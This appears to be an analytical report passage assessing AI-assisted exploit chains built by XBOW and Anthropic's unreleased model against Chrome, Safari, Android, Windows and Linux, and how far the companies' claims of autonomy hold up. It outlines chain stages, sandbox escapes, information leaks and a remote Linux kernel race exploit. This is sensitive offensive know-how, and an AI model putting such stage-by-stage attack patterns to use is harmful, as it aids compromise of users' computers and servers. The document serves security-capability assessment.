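The highest tier of ExploitBench still falls short of a full chain. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of a browser tab, which would still leave an attacker inside Chrome's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley ran V8 in a separate shell, so the test didn't include that sandbox. ExploitGym's V8 tasks also leave it out. Its kernel tasks cover a possible later stage, but no task requires a model to start in V8 and finish in the kernel.

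Multiplying the success rates for separate stages gives a misleading estimate of the ability to build a full chain. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws and 3 of 193 kernel flaws. At those rates, if one flaw of each kind were picked at random, it would have exploits for both in about one pair in 700. But an attacker who can choose needs only one usable flaw at each stage. The calculation also leaves out the work of joining the stages, and the flaws come from different versions of the software, so no single computer would have all of them.

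Tests on real systems without a supplied flaw are closer to what an attacker faces. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several zero-days in real software and hardware. It failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and any in the most difficult group, even though it had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

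## Working chains against Chrome, Safari and Linux, August to October 2026

In October 2026 two companies published accounts of attacks that got past Chrome's outer sandbox, which ExploitBench leaves out. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, described a chain that its researchers and AI agents had built in August. It led from a web page to code running outside Chrome on Windows. Two weeks later Anthropic described five attacks by an unreleased model, including a different chain against Chrome on a Mac. Google paid XBOW for a working chain, which is strong confirmation that it existed, but XBOW's researchers steered the work throughout. Anthropic reports much less human help, but its account is much harder for outsiders to check.

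### XBOW's three stages

The XBOW chain used three zero-days. The first gave the attacker control of memory inside V8's sandbox, the second allowed a single write of the attacker's choice outside it, and the third, in Chrome's crash handler, Crashpad, let the attacker run code on the computer itself. The victim only had to load a page. The chain counts as full because it ended with code running outside every sandbox, even though XBOW didn't attack the Windows kernel.

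Dolan-Gavitt points out that the second stage exploited a mistake in another part of the renderer rather than breaking V8's sandbox. That part trusted data that the sandbox was never designed to protect. An attacker who can't defeat a mitigation may still find nearby code that relies on it for protection it doesn't provide.

Two of the three flaws have public identifiers, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) lists both as High severity, one step below Critical. Someone who read the two entries separately in Chrome's release notes would have had no reason to think that anyone had combined the flaws into a complete attack.

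XBOW's demonstration opened Calculator from a signed copy of Chrome Beta, the version Google releases for wider testing before the stable one. A signed copy is an official build, so it is much closer to real use than the engine shells in Anthropic's Firefox tests, though it wasn't quite the browser most people had that week. XBOW's claim that such an attack affected about a billion people comes from its own publicity.

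### What the agents did and what the researchers did

XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August. Its researchers divided the work into parallel campaigns rather than asking one agent for a complete exploit. One campaign searched broadly for flaws, three each worked on one of the three barriers, and one joined the results. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

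Dolan-Gavitt says the agents searched the source code, tested ideas, built proofs of concept and developed the stages of the exploit. The researchers chose targets, supplied background, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which components to join. The Hacker News describes the agents' exploit code as first drafts, which suggests that someone revised it.

The agents therefore carried out most of the steps that earlier evidence had left in doubt, including building primitives and getting past both sandboxes. But the researchers made the decisions that matter most when a search goes wrong, such as when to abandon a promising flaw and what to try next. This looks like A3 at most on the autonomy scale of Lbath and colleagues, because people prepared the targets and helped the agents as they worked.

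It is also unclear how many people took part. Dolan-Gavitt writes of "XBOW researchers", while The Hacker News says he was the only researcher and built the awarded chain with the agents. XBOW's press release, which 中央社 carried in Chinese as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), also mentions one researcher, and attributes the result to the model combined with XBOW's decades of experience in offensive security. Clint Gibler, who leads cyber research at OpenAI, says in the same release that an XBOW researcher found the flaws using OpenAI's model. Neither company presents the chain as the model's work alone, although both would benefit commercially if it were.

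GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the researchers' choices mattered a great deal. The model had scored only 5.5 per cent in OpenAI's test on recent V8 flaws, but an expert who could pick the flaw, run many agents at once and drop failing searches got much better results from it. The results are compatible because OpenAI's test assigned the flaws, while XBOW could use any it found.

Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes a case with less steering. Sol Ultra, a more intensive setting of the same model, built a full renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome with "limited nudges". It delegated parts of the work to other agents and checked its assumptions before relying on them. The set-up resembled ExploitBench. This is evidence that a model can do the first half of a Chrome attack with little help, but it doesn't show how much help XBOW's agents needed with the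 second half.

XBOW also prepared for failure by developing backup routes and giving each stage a clean connection to the next, so that the team could replace one flaw without rebuilding the rest of the chain. When Google turned out to know already about a flaw in one version of the chain, XBOW swapped in another. An attacker with a single route would have had to start that stage again. XBOW could make the swap because its agents had found more than one usable flaw and someone had planned the chain to have interchangeable parts.

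### Six days, and the months before them

Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models, a full Chrome chain would have taken a team of four around six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. Compared with one researcher working for six days, that implies a more than hundredfold reduction in labor.

The comparison comes from a company that sells this kind of system, and it compares an estimate for one team with the best result of another. The six days also exclude much of the earlier work. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. By August its researchers had already built a full chain and presumably had code and instructions they could reuse. About seven months passed between the staff meeting and the awarded chain, which is within Dolan-Gavitt's own range of six to nine months for a human team. But XBOW finished two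 chains in that time and probably didn't work on them continuously, so the agents may still have saved time. The two months for the first chain are a fairer comparison with that range, and imply that XBOW finished three to four and a half times as fast.

Calif, the company that had earlier used Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, took longer to build its chain. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome attack that joined five flaws. Calif found the first in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June, after three months of part-time work with Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Calif credits AI with a large share of the work, and Google paid the company $117,000.

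Calif calls this a full chain on Windows. It led from V8 to Chrome's GPU process, which handles graphics. That process has more rights than a renderer but normally runs in its own, looser sandbox, so the attack may not meet the stricter definition used here. XBOW says its own award, announced in October, was the first for a full chain under rules Google introduced in April. If so, Google didn't pay for Calif's attack as a full chain. The attack is still evidence that by June a second team could cross at least one process boundary in Chrome with AI doing much of the work.

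The $40,000 is XBOW's estimate, reconstructed from saved logs, of what the six days of use would have cost at OpenAI's ordinary prices. It is ten times what Anthropic spent on Opus 4.6's attempts to exploit Firefox. It doesn't include the researchers' pay, the first chain or the other work done since January. Anyone repeating the result would need the expertise as well as the money, and might not get the same help from the public model, since OpenAI's usual safety filters had blocked GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym.

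### What Google confirmed

Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of the flaws, those in V8 and Crashpad. Google fixed the Crashpad flaw on 25 August and the V8 flaw on 3 September, 27 days after XBOW finished the chain. The same series of updates fixed the image-decoder flaw, which has no confirmed public identifier. XBOW's press release lists it as CVE-2026-85045, but Google and XBOW's technical account both use that number for the V8 flaw.

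Google's payment is the most valuable confirmation because the company offers its $250,000 reward for a full chain that works, while a fix shows only that a flaw was real and worth repairing. According to XBOW's release, Google's engineers also reproduced the exploits. XBOW's account is the only source for the six days, the $40,000 and the division of work between people and agents.

The amount of the award is weak evidence of how the chain compares with human work. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes an equal payment in 2025 to a person known online as Micky, for a flaw in the system Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. Micky's exploit opened Calculator and worked 70 to 80 per cent of the time. XBOW's award matched that record, but Google had changed its rules between the two payments, so the equal sums don't mean that the attacks were equally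 difficult.

### Anthropic's five cases

*Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 27 October 2026, describes "five attack chains" produced by an unreleased research model that the company had used over the previous few months. The model attacked well-known products, but only some of the attacks meet the definition of a full chain.

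| Target | What the attacker needs | Result | Full chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | The victim opens a web page | Code runs outside the browser's sandboxes | Yes |
| Safari | The victim opens a web page | The page reads data from other sites where the victim is signed in | No |
| Android | The locked phone and a USB connection | The attacker copies photos and other data | No |
| Windows | A server that answers HTTP/3 requests | The server crashes | No |
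| Linux | A server with a multipath TCP listener | The attacker runs commands with full control | Yes, judged by its result |

The clearest case is Chrome, where the model used four flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). The first corrupted memory inside V8, and the second got past V8's sandbox and gave control of the renderer. The third exposed memory that should have been inaccessible, revealing the layout of the more privileged browser process. The fourth allowed code to run outside the renderer's sandbox. On an ordinary Mac, Calculator opened within seconds of the page loading.

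This chain included a separate information leak. The model had to recognise that it needed a leak and find one that worked from inside a compromised renderer. Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym tests this step. The quick demonstration suggests that the exploit didn't depend on many retries, though one run is not enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

XBOW and Anthropic both produced working exploit chains, but on different operating systems, with different models and different ways through the outer sandbox. Two chains in three months make it less likely that the results depended on one or two exceptionally convenient flaws, as most of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits did.

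Anthropic also says it reported 62 Chrome flaws that received public identifiers and that Google had fixed by version 156, released on 20 October. All were rated High or Critical, and 13 were sandbox escapes. Anthropic's team had found none of the sandbox escapes fixed in Firefox 148, so the Chrome findings are much better evidence that its models can supply the sandbox escape needed for a full browser attack. The figure doesn't mean that the model built 13 working escapes.

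### Safari, Android and Windows

The Safari attack let any website read what the victim could see on other sites, such as email or a bank account. Browsers are built to prevent this, and for many criminals this access would be as useful as control of the computer. But the reported result was access to data inside the browser, with no code running outside it. Mythos Preview and Anthropic's researchers had achieved a similar result in April. Apple fixed the Safari flaws in an update for iPhones and iPads on 29 June.

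The Android attack required physical access to the phone. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms*, reports that the model extracted files from a locked Google Pixel 9 in controlled tests. This is a serious security failure because a lock screen is meant to protect a stolen phone from the person holding it. The attack differs from a remote browser attack because the attacker can plug in a cable and keep trying for as long as they have the phone. Ticong also reports only that the model copied data, not that it took control of the operating system.

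The Windows attack is the weakest evidence about exploitation. It crashed a server over the network through the server's support for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, and the attacker could keep the server down by repeating it. That would be a serious problem for whoever ran the server, but the crash gives the attacker no primitive and no code execution, so "attack chain" is a loose term for it. The case is closer to the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found than to a browser chain.

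These three cases still add some evidence of breadth to the Chrome result, because they involve software from three different companies and three quite different kinds of security barrier. They add very little to the estimate of how often the model could complete a full chain.

### Remote control of a Linux server

In the Linux case, an attacker with only a network connection to the server could run commands as root, the account with full rights over the machine. The attacker needed no password and no action from anyone using the server. The attack worked only if the server was running a program that was waiting for connections over multipath TCP, an extension of TCP that lets one connection use several network routes at once.

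The exploit meets the definition of a full chain by its result, but a remote kernel attack has no sandbox to escape, and the published descriptions name one flaw, a race condition in the code that sets up new connections. The model apparently used it first to learn where the kernel was in memory and then to take control. Compared with the Chrome chain, this is weaker evidence of an ability to join flaws across several barriers and stronger evidence of an ability to get a lot of power from one awkward flaw.

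The flaw was hard to exploit because it made the kernel read memory it had already freed, which is much less useful to an attacker than a write. The ksmbd flaw that o3 found seemed to have the same limitation. If the descriptions are complete, the model used an invalid read to take control of the machine.

The attacker could also keep trying after a failed attempt. *Linux Kernel CVE-2026-98432* (Alum, 2026) summarises Anthropic's explanation that losing the race made only one connection attempt fail and didn't crash the machine. The exploit took about 48 minutes to find a kernel address and roughly five more to run commands. Address randomisation therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the attack's duration but, as Cook's distinction would suggest, didn't stop it.

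In April, Mythos Preview found several remote Linux flaws but exploited none of them. Both the model and the flaw were different in October, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models improved in six months. The newer model may be better at exploitation. It may also have found a flaw that allowed unlimited retries, when April's flaws did not. To separate these explanations, testers would have to give Mythos Preview the October flaw, or the newer model the April flaws, with the same tools and budget.

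Even so, the October exploit is stronger evidence than Mythos Preview's remote attack on FreeBSD, because on Linux the model had to get past address randomisation, which FreeBSD's kernel lacked.

The Linux kernel team scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, while The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) found scores between 5.9 and 8.1 from Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE. Red Hat published both the lowest and the highest of those, one on its web page and the other in an advisory file. It considered the race hard to win, but Anthropic's result suggests that an attacker can win it in under an hour in a laboratory, where the connection may have been faster and steadier than over the internet.

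The multipath TCP condition covers more programs than it might seem to. Programs have to request the feature, but many proxies and other server programs are written in Go, which can request it by default. Alum, who writes for a company that sells server monitoring, cites a warning from Go's developers that Go programs have done this since version 1.24 when they wait for connections on Linux. The developers also stress that the flaw isn't specific to multipath TCP, and Red Hat treats any reachable TCP service as a possible trigger. Turning multipath TCP off would block the attack that Anthropic demonstrated but leave the flaw in place.

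### Patches, credits and the human share

Vendors' records confirm some of the five cases more fully than others. Google credits "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" with particular Chrome fixes, though not with all 62. Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude with specific repairs, and Ge is credited in the Linux fix with reporting the flaw. For Windows, the public record doesn't name a finder. The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix, so the evidence for it is Anthropic's statement that Google made it.

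These records are good evidence that Anthropic's researchers found real flaws with Claude's help, but weaker evidence of the exploits. The Linux records describe the race condition and its fix but don't mention multipath TCP. Anthropic is the only source for that part of the attack, and it has not published the exploit. Withholding it was sensible because, although the kernel's developers had fixed the flaw, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had no repaired kernel on 29 October, two days after the announcement.

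Google's award gives XBOW's chain stronger outside support than Anthropic's Chrome chain has, because Google had a financial reason to check XBOW's chain before paying. Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's complete exploit. But developers have confirmed Anthropic's findings before, and the fixes match the parts of the attack it described, so it would be wrong to conclude that its chain probably didn't work.

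The largest gap is how much of the work people did. Anthropic says it took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". It also says the attacks need "little to no user interaction", but that refers to what the victim has to do, not to how the exploits were built. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic doesn't break down what a person did at each step, or identify the model beyond calling it an unreleased research model.

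"Initial prompting" could mean a one-line request to attack Chrome, or long instructions that name a component, explain its defences and suggest the kind of flaw to look for. In his 2025 experiment, Heelan sent o3 no further messages after the first, but he had already chosen the code and the type of flaw. A person can also shape the result without messaging the model during a run, by stopping unpromising runs and starting new ones from the best partial exploit.

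Anthropic said in April that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find remote attacks overnight and had woken to a complete working exploit. That makes it more believable that a later model needed little technical guidance. But those engineers worked at Anthropic and could use harnesses that its specialists had written, and Anthropic didn't say in that account that the overnight exploits were browser chains.

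XBOW disclosed more about what people did and claimed less autonomy for its agents. It named the decisions that people kept, but didn't count them or show which ones the agents couldn't have made. For both companies' chains, logs marking every human message, together with the number of abandoned attempts, would show whether a person mostly supplied permission and computing time or repeatedly rescued a failing search.
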